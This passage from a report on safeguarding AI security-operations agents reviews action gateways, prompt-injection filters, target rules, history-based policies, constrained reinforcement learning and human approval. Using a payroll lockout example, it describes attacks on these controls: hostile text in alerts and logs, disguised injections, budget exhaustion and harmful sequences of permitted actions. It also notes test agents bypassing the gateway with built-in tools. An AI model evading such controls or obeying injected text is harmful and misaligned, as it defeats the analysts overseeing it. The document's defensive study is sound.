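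David C also passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, the rule would stop a SOC agent from responding to anything, because it constantly processes text from strangers who have no privileges. A more practical approach is to go through the agent's actions and ask what would happen if an attacker could trigger each one at will. Ending the clerk's session would only make the clerk sign in again, but isolating the payroll server could delay two thousand people's wages without the attacker having to break into anything.

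### The checks on a proposed action

Suppose the agent asks to disable the clerk's account. The request goes to a gateway on a separate machine, which applies a series of checks and stops at the first failure.

1. Permitted action: the gateway refuses any action that the policy doesn't list.
2. Valid arguments: the request must name a real account, in the right format, with nothing extra attached.
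3. Protected assets: the gateway refuses targets that are too important to touch automatically.
4. Authority: whoever is behind the request must have the right to make it.
5. Rate limit: the agent must not have taken too many actions recently.
6. Approval: if the policy requires it, the gateway waits for an analyst to approve this action on this target.
7. Execution with an expiry time: the gateway sends the command and schedules its reversal.
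8. Logging: the gateway records the request and what happened to it, even if an earlier check refused it.

Approval comes after the policy check so that analysts don't spend time on requests the policy would refuse. Kodathala's gateway also doesn't count refused requests toward the rate limit, because otherwise an attacker could use up the agent's allowance with requests that would be refused. Refusals still belong in the log. As David C notes, attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed requests may be the first sign of one.

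A security agent's authority is the hardest thing to check. In Kodathala's system, each user's software adds a cryptographic signature to every message, and the agent's requests carry the authority of the last person whose signature the gateway verified. An attacker who poses as the head of security in a log entry therefore gains no authority. But when an alert starts the investigation, no user has sent the agent a message, so the policy has to give the agent some limited authority of its own. An attacker can then try to misuse that authority by putting instructions in the alert. Kodathala acknowledges that signatures don't help when an injection acts under legitimate authority. Only the limits on targets and rates still apply to such an injection.

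One way to decide which actions need approval is by whether they can be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that can take only reversible actions, such as ending a session, without approval. It has to attach a script for undoing each action, and it first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server. The simulation can catch only the dependencies it models, and a model of the payroll network wouldn't normally include the bank's 06:00 deadline.

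*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which is about repairing faults in online services, uses a formula instead:

RC(a) = 1 − [B(a) / Bmax] × (1 − r(a)).

B(a) is how much disruption action a would cause, Bmax is the largest disruption among the actions considered in that incident, and r(a) rates how easily someone could undo the action, from 0 to 1. The action runs automatically if RC reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it goes to a person.

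With this formula, considering a drastic option can make a milder action look safer. Suppose disabling an account affects one person and has an r of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.9. If the only alternative is ending the clerk's session, which also affects one person, then Bmax is 1 and disabling the account scores 0.8, so it needs approval. If the agent also considers isolating a server that 2,000 people depend on, Bmax becomes 2,000 and disabling the account scores 0.9999, so it runs automatically. A SOC that used this formula should fix Bmax in advance.

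All these checks fail if the agent has another way to act, like the built-in tools that let agents bypass the gateway in Kodathala's tests. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep every password and key on the gateway, which uses them only after allowing a request. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no password or key to sign in with.

### A policy for the payroll case

A short policy for the payroll department's agent might look like this:

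> The agent may end a session, disable an employee's account or isolate a machine, and nothing else. The target must be an account that successfully signed in, or a machine that account used, according to the sign-in service's record of the alert. The agent may not isolate the payroll server or the sign-in server, or disable an emergency administrator's account. It may act only while the alert is open and may take no more than ten actions an hour. Before it disables an account or isolates a machine, the on-call analyst must approve that action on that target. A disabled account becomes active again after two hours, with a new password, unless an analyst extends the lockout. The gateway logs every request.

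Without the word "successfully" in the second rule, any username in the alert would be a valid target, and an attacker could make the payroll director a candidate for a lockout by typing the director's username at the sign-in page.

Here is how the gateway handles two requests, with the payroll server counted among the machines that the account used:

| Check | Disable the clerk's account, 02:16:02 | Isolate the payroll server, 02:17:10 |
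|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Pass | Pass |
| Valid arguments | Pass: the account signed in at 02:14 | Pass: the account used the server |
| Protected assets | Pass | Refused: the server is on the list |
| Authority | Pass: the alert is open | Not reached |
| Rate limit | Pass: first action this hour | Not reached |
| Approval | Pass: the analyst approved it at 02:15:40 | Not reached |
| Execution | Disabled at 02:16:03, until 04:16:03 | None |
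| Logging | Request, approval and result | Request and reason for refusal |

The expiry time allows for a mistake. If the clerk is innocent and nobody notices the lockout, the account reopens at 04:16, in time for the one-hour pay run to finish before the bank's deadline. A four-hour lockout would last until 06:16, too late for the pay run to meet that deadline. The new password prevents a thief who knew the old one from logging back in at 04:16.

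If the thief has found a second way into the payroll server, the refusal delays the response, because the agent can't cut the server off and someone has to wake a person who can.

### An agent with a closed list of actions

Koutidis and colleagues built a SOC agent that works largely along these lines and tested it themselves. Three of the four work for Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus, and the fourth is at the University of Thessaly.

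The agent can choose from six actions: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template. It names an action and a target but never writes a command. Separate software checks the target's format, inserts the target into a ready-made command for the machine's operating system, and scans the result for characters that could turn it into a different command. Hostile text can therefore influence which action and target the agent chooses, but it can't introduce a new command. The software also caps the number of actions in each cycle and makes the agent wait before repeating an action against the same target.

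A filter built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit screens what the model reads and writes. To test it, the team took 150 prompts from three published collections used to test whether chatbots resist harmful requests, and placed them inside realistic log entries. They disguised 50 more, for example by encoding the text, for a total of 200 hostile entries. They also added 1,000 harmless log lines from Linux, Windows and two kinds of server software. The main model was Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

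| Set-up | Hostile entries caught | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.31 s |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Pattern check, then full filter | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s |
| Small model first, full filter only if suspicious | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.18 s |

The full filter is slow because a harmless entry needs three model calls in a row: one to check the input, one to do the work and one to check the output. The pattern check uses no model. It caught all 50 disguised entries without a false alarm, but it can't detect undisguised hostile text. The fast version screened entries first with a model of 3 billion parameters, and any hostile text that model missed got through. When the full filter rechecked the entries the small model had passed, detection returned to 95.0%, but the time saving disappeared. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the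 full filter is fast enough for responses that a person approves, but too slow for decisions such as whether to let someone sign in.

The 94.5% may not carry over to real attacks. The prompts came from collections about harmful requests to chatbots, and text written to steer a SOC agent might look much more like an ordinary log entry. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. The SOC also has to send blocked entries to a person, because otherwise an attacker could hide an alert by including text that triggers the filter.

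The team also ran three simulated attacks against the whole system, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. In a password-guessing attack, the agent proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, each time correctly, including once for an alert with hostile text added. In an attack that ran a malicious program, it rightly proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field. The third attack was the closest to the payroll case because the attacker was using a valid account. The agent proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed disabling the account.

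Koutidis and colleagues overstate the limits' effect when they conclude that the limits contained both mistakes. The format check would have stopped the wrong target only because the value didn't look like a process number, and a wrong number in the right format would have passed. Blocking the address was a permitted action with a valid target, so the limits would not have stopped it, even though a thief with a working password could have signed in again from another address. Nothing ran in the test, because the team had set every action to require manual approval.

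### Valid requests for the wrong target

A request can pass every format check and still name the wrong machine. The closed list would have allowed McAfee's 2010 mistake of quarantining svchost.exe, because quarantining a file is a permitted action and svchost.exe is a valid filename.

One answer is to limit an action's targets to those the task involves, as the second rule of the payroll policy does. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rule on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks containing hostile text meant to divert an agent. The paper's gateway allowed a message or payment only if the user had named the recipient or the organisation's directory listed it, and allowed risky actions such as deletions only if the user had asked for them. It blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that needed an action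 with side effects (88.9%), and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The team replayed scripted actions instead of running a live model, so the test doesn't show what an agent would try after a refusal.

The attacks that got through used permitted actions on permitted targets. In one, the agent sent a malicious link to a real colleague, and the gateway allowed it because the recipient was in the directory and the gateway didn't check the message itself. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated banking. Their constraint stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

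Ali and colleagues also tested a risk score, using a separate set of 2,000 artificial requests. The score combined signs of hostile text with facts about the user and the data, and the gateway refused any request above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more of the 1,093 attacks, but also 77 more of the 555 legitimate requests. A plain rule requiring the target to belong to the requester's own organisation did better, blocking 53 attacks that ordinary role checks had missed and no legitimate requests. The team designed both the attacks and the rules, so the exact numbers mean little, but a SOC would probably benefit from writing specific rules about targets before it tries to score risk.

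Rules about which targets a tool may act on also can't catch false alarms. A tool that locks out a clerk for logging in while travelling has acted on a permitted target, but the lockout is still a mistake.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

The payroll policy requires approval to disable an account but not to end a session, and it allows the agent ten actions an hour. The agent could therefore end the clerk's session every six minutes all night. The clerk would never finish the one-hour pay run, and the agent would have effectively disabled the account without approval.

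A gateway that checks each request separately can't detect harm that arises only from a combination of requests. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time. A tighter rate limit helps, but a limit low enough to rule out every bad combination would also stop the agent from responding to a large attack. *ToolGuardian* (2026) concludes that accurate enforcement needs rules about combinations of actions.

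Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, supports such rules. It works with any kind of agent. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the later events that it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules that can refer to this history. The gap in the payroll policy would need a rule like this one, in a simplified form of FORGE's notation:

Deny(a) :- EndsSession(a, account), EndedTwiceTonight(account), not Approved(account).

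The gateway blocks the agent from ending more than two sessions for that account tonight unless an analyst has approved another.

On AgentDojo, FORGE's rules cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. With and without the rules, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each step, which is itself a mild defence. When there was no attack, the rules reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. But in simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. Refusals there came with a reason, which probably helped the agents correct their mistakes.

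| | Koutidis and colleagues | Palumbo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | A closed list of six actions, with format checks | Written rules about an action and its history |
| Takes earlier actions into account | Only through a waiting period and a cap | Yes |
| Median delay | 14.14 s for a call through the text filter | Under 1 ms for a check, plus time for retries |
| Test tasks | Security alerts and log entries | Office work, customer service and drug-safety research |

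A SOC would need to narrow FORGE's rule that blocks an outgoing message if untrusted text and confidential data have both influenced it. Almost everything a SOC agent does follows from reading attackers' text, and much of it involves confidential data, so the rule could stop the agent from asking an outside service about a suspicious address. A narrower rule might allow a query containing only an address copied from a particular log field.

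Neither test involved carrying out responses in a working SOC. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across research on agents that run networks and computer systems, with fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose but much thinner evidence for agents that change things. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), for example, is designed to send high-impact responses to an analyst and to begin each execution with a dry run, which logs the planned changes without making them. But Roy and Singh tested only how the prototype reasons about an alert and ranks possible responses, on an artificial network of 50 machines.

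### When the policy is wrong

Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE enforces whatever policy it receives. If the policy permits an unsafe action, FORGE will allow it. A mistake in the policy, like one in a fixed rule, recurs in every case.

Yu and colleagues measured how often such mistakes arise when a language model turns a written policy into enforceable rules. Simple software checks had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that the agent needed for authentication, so it could never have started work. A SOC could make the same mistake by requiring an analyst's approval before the agent does anything, which would block the queries the analyst needs in order to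 decide.

The software checks find rules that can't work at all. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from an unconstrained agent to find rules that work but refuse the wrong things. One draft rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in sessions where the agent had done its job correctly. The payroll company could likewise test a draft policy on last year's lockouts before enforcing it. Replaying records is less useful for finding rules that permit too much, because the records won't include harmful requests that nobody has made yet.

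Another approach is to write a new policy for each task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program that isn't a language model checks whether each revision would give the agent more freedom. If so, the revision needs approval, as only 6% of revisions did. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the team approved every revision automatically.

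When Yu and colleagues reran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller model, Progent cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%. Their own system, which used fixed rules from a written policy, cut them to zero. All 16 attacks that beat Progent involved requests that didn't name the account to pay, such as a request to pay a bill in a file, so a policy drafted from the request couldn't rule out the attacker's account. This would be a bigger problem in a SOC, where the task usually comes from an alert and attackers write part of the alert, so people should write a security agent's policy in advance.

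Even a perfect policy for actions does little to prevent an agent from wrongly doing nothing. If hostile text persuades the agent to close the payroll alert as benign, the agent sends no command for the gateway to refuse. The SOC can narrow this gap by treating closing an alert as an action with its own checks. For example, the gateway could refuse to close a payroll alert until the agent has searched the log of newly registered phones. The gateway can confirm that the search took place, but whether the agent interprets the results sensibly still depends on the model.

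## Limits learned in training

A gateway blocks a bad request after the model has made it. Developers can also train a response policy to rarely make one. This protection is weaker than a gateway, because the policy can still break a limit it has learned. But training can affect every choice the policy makes, including those no engineer thought to write a rule about.

### Why reward alone leads to too much disruption

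In reinforcement learning, a policy starts by acting almost at random, and training makes the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. The policy learns how the reward changes when a payroll server goes offline, but not what the server is for.

The earlier example gave an outage a penalty of 1 point. Without that penalty, a policy would lose no points for isolating the payroll server, and the best policy would do so whenever anything looked slightly odd. Designers have to guess how large the penalty should be. A company may know that it can tolerate two outages a month without knowing whether a penalty of 1 point or 5 points would produce that number.

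### Turning a budget into a price

A constrained decision problem lets the designers state the limit itself. The policy should

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ cₖ,ₜ] ≤ Bₖ for every k.

The first expression is the expected total reward, as before. The term cₖ,ₜ is the amount of harm of type k that the policy causes at step t, such as the number of machines it takes offline. Bₖ is the limit on the total harm of that type over an episode, which is one simulated attack from start to finish.

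Training software can handle the budgets with a Lagrangian, a formula that turns each budget into a price:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σₖ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − Bₖ).

J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and Cₖ(π) is its expected cost of type k. The multiplier λₖ, which is never negative, is the price of one more unit of that cost. The software improves the policy at the current prices, then adjusts each price and repeats:

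λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (cost − Bₖ)).

Here "cost" is the average over the latest batch of episodes, and η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. If the policy averages 355 rebuilt machines per episode against a budget of 50, with η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0, the new penalty is 0 + 0.01 × (355 − 50) = 3.05. Rebuilding a machine is then worthwhile only if it saves more than 3.05 points of reward. If the next batch averages 15 rebuilds, the penalty falls by 0.35 to 2.70. The designers choose only the budget, and training searches for the penalty that keeps the policy within it.

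### A test in a simulated network

CAGE Challenge 4 is a public competition built around a simulated network. Its organisers designed it to test whether teams of learning agents can defend an enterprise, according to Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the attacker starts in a contractor's network and occasionally gains another machine when a simulated employee falls for phishing. Five defending agents each guard part of the network for 500 steps. They can look for intruders, plant decoys, remove malicious programs, block traffic between zones, or wipe and rebuild a machine, an action called "Restore".

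The team loses points when employees can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better.

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, added three budgets per episode:

- 50 Restores, standing in for downtime;
- 10 Restores made when the agent could see no alert, standing in for responses to false alarms;
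- 20 changes to which zones may exchange traffic, standing in for firewall disruption.

In the main comparison, each of four methods was trained three times, from different random starting points (seeds), for 200 episodes each time. The table shows three of the four methods, along with three simple policies that do not learn.

| Policy | Restores per episode | Episodes over the downtime budget | Average score |
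|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Choose valid actions at random | 426.1 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Restore on every malware alert | 115.9 | 100% | −8,124 |
| Learn from reward alone (MAPPO-GAT) | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Learn with budgets (C-MAPPO-GAT) | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| Learn with budgets and further safeguards (ACD³-GAT) | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

Every method that learned without budgets broke the downtime limit in every episode. The agents guard seven subnets with at most 16 machines each, so 355 Restores is more than three per machine. With budgets, C-MAPPO-GAT broke the limit in two of 600 episodes. Violation rates stayed similar in further runs of 300 episodes, at 0.7% for C-MAPPO-GAT and 14.3% for ACD³-GAT.

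But both constrained methods scored worse than doing nothing. Silva argues that a lower score is a necessary tradeoff, because no SOC could deploy a policy that breaks its budget every time. That is reasonable, but a program that does nothing also stays within the downtime budget every time and scores higher. The study shows that budgets can restrain a policy, but it doesn't show that the restrained policy can still defend a network.

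Silva's study also does not show how much of the restraint the policies learned. Both constrained methods had a fallback that blocked actions that counted against a budget once it ran out, and Silva did not test the penalties and the fallback separately.

The poor defence may be due to short training. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator and two well-trained defenders, KEEP and H-MARL. According to a comment in KEEP's training code, the policy stops improving after about 50,000 episodes, 250 times as many as Silva used. Neither defender had a budget for Restores, yet KEEP ordered about 77 per episode and scored −187, while H-MARL ordered about 37 and scored −136. H-MARL's average is within Silva's budget of 50, so learning from reward alone doesn't always lead to hundreds of Restores.

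One reason may be that the simulator deducts a point for every Restore, a penalty missing from its published list of rewards. Even so, KEEP disrupted more than it needed to. Just before its Restores finished, the attacker was on only 45.6% of the machines being restored.

### Why a good average can hide bad episodes

ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 Restores, which is within the budget of 50, and still broke the budget in 13.8% of episodes. Both can be true because the constrained problem limits only the average. If nine episodes cost 40 each and a tenth costs 120, the average is

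(9 × 40 + 120) / 10 = 48.

The policy has met its constraint, although one episode in ten used more than twice the budget. The multiplier would fall by 0.02, reducing the penalty on Restores. For a company, nine nights without disruption don't make up for one on which the tool rebuilds the payroll server and delays everyone's wages.

Silva acknowledges that the update controls the average cost, not the violation rate. The overruns in the study were probably much smaller than in this example, because the fallback blocks Restores once 50 have been used. But the fallback checks the budget only before each step, so with 49 used, all five agents could still order a Restore at once and bring the total to 54.

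Designers can limit the violation rate directly by giving each episode a cost of 1 if it exceeds the original budget and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of episodes that exceed the budget, so a limit of 0.01 allows one violation per 100 episodes. However, this gives the policy less to learn from, because at that rate more than nine in ten batches of eight episodes would contain no violations. The new cost is also the same for 51 Restores as for 500, so designers might want to keep the original budget as well.

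### Forbidding actions while the policy runs

An action mask removes forbidden actions from the list before the policy selects one. A shield checks the selected action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Both resemble the gateway's checks, but developers can also use them during training so that the policy learns to work within their limits.

*SENTINEL-RL* uses a mask to stop its policy from deciding too early. The policy can query the endpoint software, the account directory, threat intelligence or the firewall, or it can finish with a verdict. The mask removes the verdict option until the policy has gathered supporting evidence from at least two distinct sources. Suppose that after one query the policy would choose the verdict with a probability of 60% and each of the four queries with 10%. The mask sets the verdict's probability to zero and scales up each query's to 25%, so the policy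 has to make another query. The rule applies to every verdict, so it also prevents the policy from dismissing an alert after a single query.

The rule guarantees that a procedure is followed, but not that the answer is correct. For example, the account directory and the firewall count as two sources, but both may be reporting the same harmless trip by a travelling clerk. *SENTINEL-RL* tested its policy on eight days of records from a real network that included a staged attack. About 9% of the events the policy flagged were not attacks, and it missed about 13% of the attack events. The test did not include a comparison with the mask switched off, so the results don't show how much the two-source rule helped.

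It is also unclear whether this policy learned any restraint in training. In the description of the experiment, a correct verdict earned 1 point and anything else earned 0, but in the discussion of deployment, the reward penalised disruption to the business.

A shield's guarantee depends on knowing how much of a budget each action will use, observing the true state of the network, checking every action, and always having a safe alternative. Restores are easy to count, so Silva's shield can meet the first condition for its Restore budget. Its estimate of the attack is much less reliable. The shield lowers a machine's estimated chance of compromise by 95% after a Restore and by 70% after a program is removed, and Silva set both values by hand. The estimate for each machine also starts from its alerts, so an attacker who triggers none may appear to pose no risk.

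The safe alternative is the hardest part to guarantee in cyber defence. When Silva's shield permits no action, the agent does nothing, which keeps it within its budget but doesn't stop the attacker. An attacker who knew the limit could stage 50 noisy, unimportant break-ins to use up the Restores, then start the real attack. A SOC could reduce this risk by having the tool call an analyst before the budget runs out.

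Even a simple limit can fail because of how engineers write it. Silva also tested a shield that predicts whether an action will lead to a budget overrun later in the episode. By its written rule, the shield should also have rejected any action that would immediately exceed a budget. But over 100 episodes, the agents broke the firewall budget 31% of the time and averaged 105.2 changes per episode against a budget of 20. The episodes that broke the budget must have averaged at least about 295 changes, even if every other episode used all 20.

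Judging by the rule, a likely cause is that several agents acting in the same step can push the total past 20. From then on, the shield classes every option as over budget, including doing nothing. The budget check then no longer distinguishes between options, so the shield ranks them mainly by their risk of causing downtime. Checking whether an action adds to the cost would have avoided this.

### What the simulation can show about real networks

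The simulation is good evidence that penalties and fallbacks can change how often a policy takes a disruptive action. Restores fell from 355 to 15.5, a drop far too large to be chance variation across three seeds. On unfamiliar network layouts, C-MAPPO-GAT also stayed within the downtime limit in all 120 episodes.

It is much weaker evidence about harm, because the costs are only counts. Rebuilding a spare laptop and rebuilding the payroll server each count as one Restore, whatever the time. The count of false alarms is particularly lenient, because it includes a Restore only if the agent can see no alert anywhere in its part of the network. Wiping a healthy machine therefore doesn't count if another machine there has an alert. Silva describes the budgets as test values that each organisation would have to replace with its own.

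The scores can also be misleading. The simulator discards any order sent to an agent that is still carrying out an earlier one, but it still deducts the point for a discarded Restore. H-MARL has a mask that makes it wait until the earlier order is finished. When Rice and colleagues switched off the mask, H-MARL's score fell from −136 to −282, although it carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes. The inputs Silva describes don't include whether the agent is busy, so some of the 355 Restores may never have been carried out.

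Results also depend on the simulated attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote a faster attacker that concentrates on doing damage, and both defenders lost about six times as many points against it. An attacker who adapts is even harder to simulate. Silva trained an attacker against each finished policy, and C-MAPPO-GAT's score fell by at most 476 points, compared with 1,147 for MAPPO-GAT. But C-MAPPO-GAT was already scoring about as badly as a defender that does nothing, so its score had less room to fall.

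In the original challenge, hand-written rules beat every learned agent. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which describes KEEP's approach, KEEP's agent came fifth and was the best entry not based on such rules. The winner scored −114 and KEEP −194. Silva says the winning rules avoided invalid actions, filtered alerts, and blocked traffic only when the simulated mission allowed it. Rules written without that expertise did badly. Silva's own simple rule, which restored a machine on every malware alert, scored worse than doing nothing.

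Learned agents have since closed much of the gap, partly by using human expertise. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) describes H-MARL, which divides defence into smaller tasks and uses expert knowledge to train a policy for each. Its published score of −130 would have placed third. Rice and colleagues also discuss a 2026 agent, tested on a modified version of the network, that scored −146 with a mask based on signs of compromise and −389 without it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) found that learned agents with a similar hierarchy did best in an earlier challenge on a small network. The results suggest that a SOC should compare any learned policy with well-designed rules before trusting it, though they don't show that rules are always better.

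Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a response policy trained by reinforcement learning in production. Developers can't let an agent learn by trial and error during live break-ins, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks. A company could run a trained policy on its own network and only log the actions it would have taken. The company would learn how many healthy machines the policy would have rebuilt, but not how a real attacker would have reacted.

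## Human approval and review

A gateway can hold back a lockout until an analyst approves it, but it can't verify that the decision was right. Official guidance relies on a person for that judgment, so the safeguard depends heavily on how well people review these requests.

### Before, during and after an action

Human approval means a person must consent before a particular action runs. Under human supervision, the tool acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. In a review, a person examines decisions the tool has already made, including decisions to do nothing.

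Suppose the payroll tool proposes to disable the clerk's account at 02:16 and the lockout has no expiry time. The one-hour pay run must still finish by 06:00.

| | If the clerk is innocent | If a thief is using the account |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The analyst can prevent the lockout | The thief keeps reading until the analyst answers |
| Supervision | The lockout happens, but the analyst has until 05:00 to reverse it without delaying wages | The lockout stops the thief at once |
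| Review at 09:00 | Wages are already late, but the SOC can prevent a repeat | The SOC can work out what the thief copied |

If the tool wrongly closes the alert as benign, it does so without human approval. A supervisor might notice the mistake, but the SOC is more likely to find it when reviewing closed alerts, after the thief has taken the files.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works less well when signs of trouble are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Intervention requires the opportunity, skills and resources to stop or change what the system does. An analyst who sees the lockout at 02:20 but has no permission to re-enable accounts can only monitor.

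### Setting authority for each kind of action

A SOC doesn't have to choose one arrangement for everything a tool does. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Each row sets the AI's autonomy separately for each kind of action. Zeltser adapted the levels from those used for self-driving cars, and summarises them for SANS:

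| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| Advisory | Recommends actions | Carries them out |
| Supervised | Performs actions | Approves each one first |
| Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| Independent | Acts on its own | Audits the actions afterwards |

The name "Supervised" is confusing because at that level a person approves every action in advance. Human supervision in the sense used above is closer to "Conditional", the first level at which the AI can act without approval for each action. Zeltser regards the move to "Conditional" as the biggest jump in authority.

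The rule for choosing a level is to let the AI act alone only when someone can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. Sometimes the SOC can change an action to make it reversible. In Zeltser's example, an agent removes phishing emails. If the agent deletes messages permanently, a person should approve each deletion. If it moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, it can handle routine cases alone.

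A row for the payroll agent might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Responding to suspicious sign-ins by payroll staff |
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. End a session: Conditional, at most twice a night per account. Disable an account: Supervised. Isolate the payroll server: Advisory. |
| Accountable person | Head of security operations |
| Gate | The on-call analyst approves each lockout and can reverse it |
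| Residual risk | A mistaken lockout could delay the pay run, so accounts reopen after two hours |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two mistaken lockouts in a quarter, or a new model version. The row expires on 31 March 2027. |

Zeltser sorts actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. Ending a session, disabling an account and isolating a server would all seem to be writes, although their effects could range from inconveniencing a clerk to delaying two thousand people's wages. A SOC therefore needs finer divisions, as in this row. It also has to enforce the row through permissions or a manual check, because the table itself doesn't block commands.

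Under Zeltser's scheme, an agent earns more autonomy through its track record. That works only if the record is informative. If analysts approve almost every request, an agent at the Supervised level will build up an excellent record whether or not its requests deserved approval.

Some evidence also suggests that people put off the decisions that such a table is supposed to settle. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

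The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything (an average of 10.9 rather than 18), but the share of unrequested activity it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which difference mattered, and none of the participants was acting as a security analyst. Still, a SOC that wrote "Supervised" in every cell of its matrix would have made few decisions in advance and left the rest to whoever was on call at 02:16.

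### The argument that approval makes a tool safe

The case for approval has four premises:

1. The approver has the information needed to judge the action.
2. The approver has time to use that information.
3. The approver judges independently of the tool.
4. The approver can refuse.

If all four conditions hold, the approver should stop most harmful actions, and a tool that can't act without approval should be reasonably safe. Even then, this conclusion doesn't cover attacks that the tool dismisses.

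### Information and time

Approval prompts often leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files. In 31 of them, users had approved an action from an uninformative prompt, typically one that showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

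A prompt that reads only "Disable this account?" has the same fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. The payroll prompt could add that only this clerk can approve the pay run, that the analyst can safely reverse the lockout until 05:00, and that the agent hasn't checked the travel system.

Sometimes the relevant facts lie outside the action itself, a point that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes about tasks with many steps. For example, ending the clerk's session looks harmless unless the analyst can see that the agent has already ended it nine times tonight.

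Better displays may not be enough to make human review reliable, and they could do harm in a SOC if they make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. When participants were given a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

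Time also limits human review. An analyst who gets 300 requests in an eight-hour shift and takes no breaks has 96 seconds for each. In the university SOC, one of the agent's heaviest users took a median of 7.6 minutes to close a ticket. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were under pressure, a habit known as approval fatigue.

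Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

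People were also a poor backup for the classifier. Of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, they stopped six.

Anthropic was explaining why it had made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, and they may have cared less about damage than an analyst protecting an employer would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

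In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they review, because most requests are probably safe. The same customers reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. They may also reject plans simply because they prefer a different approach.

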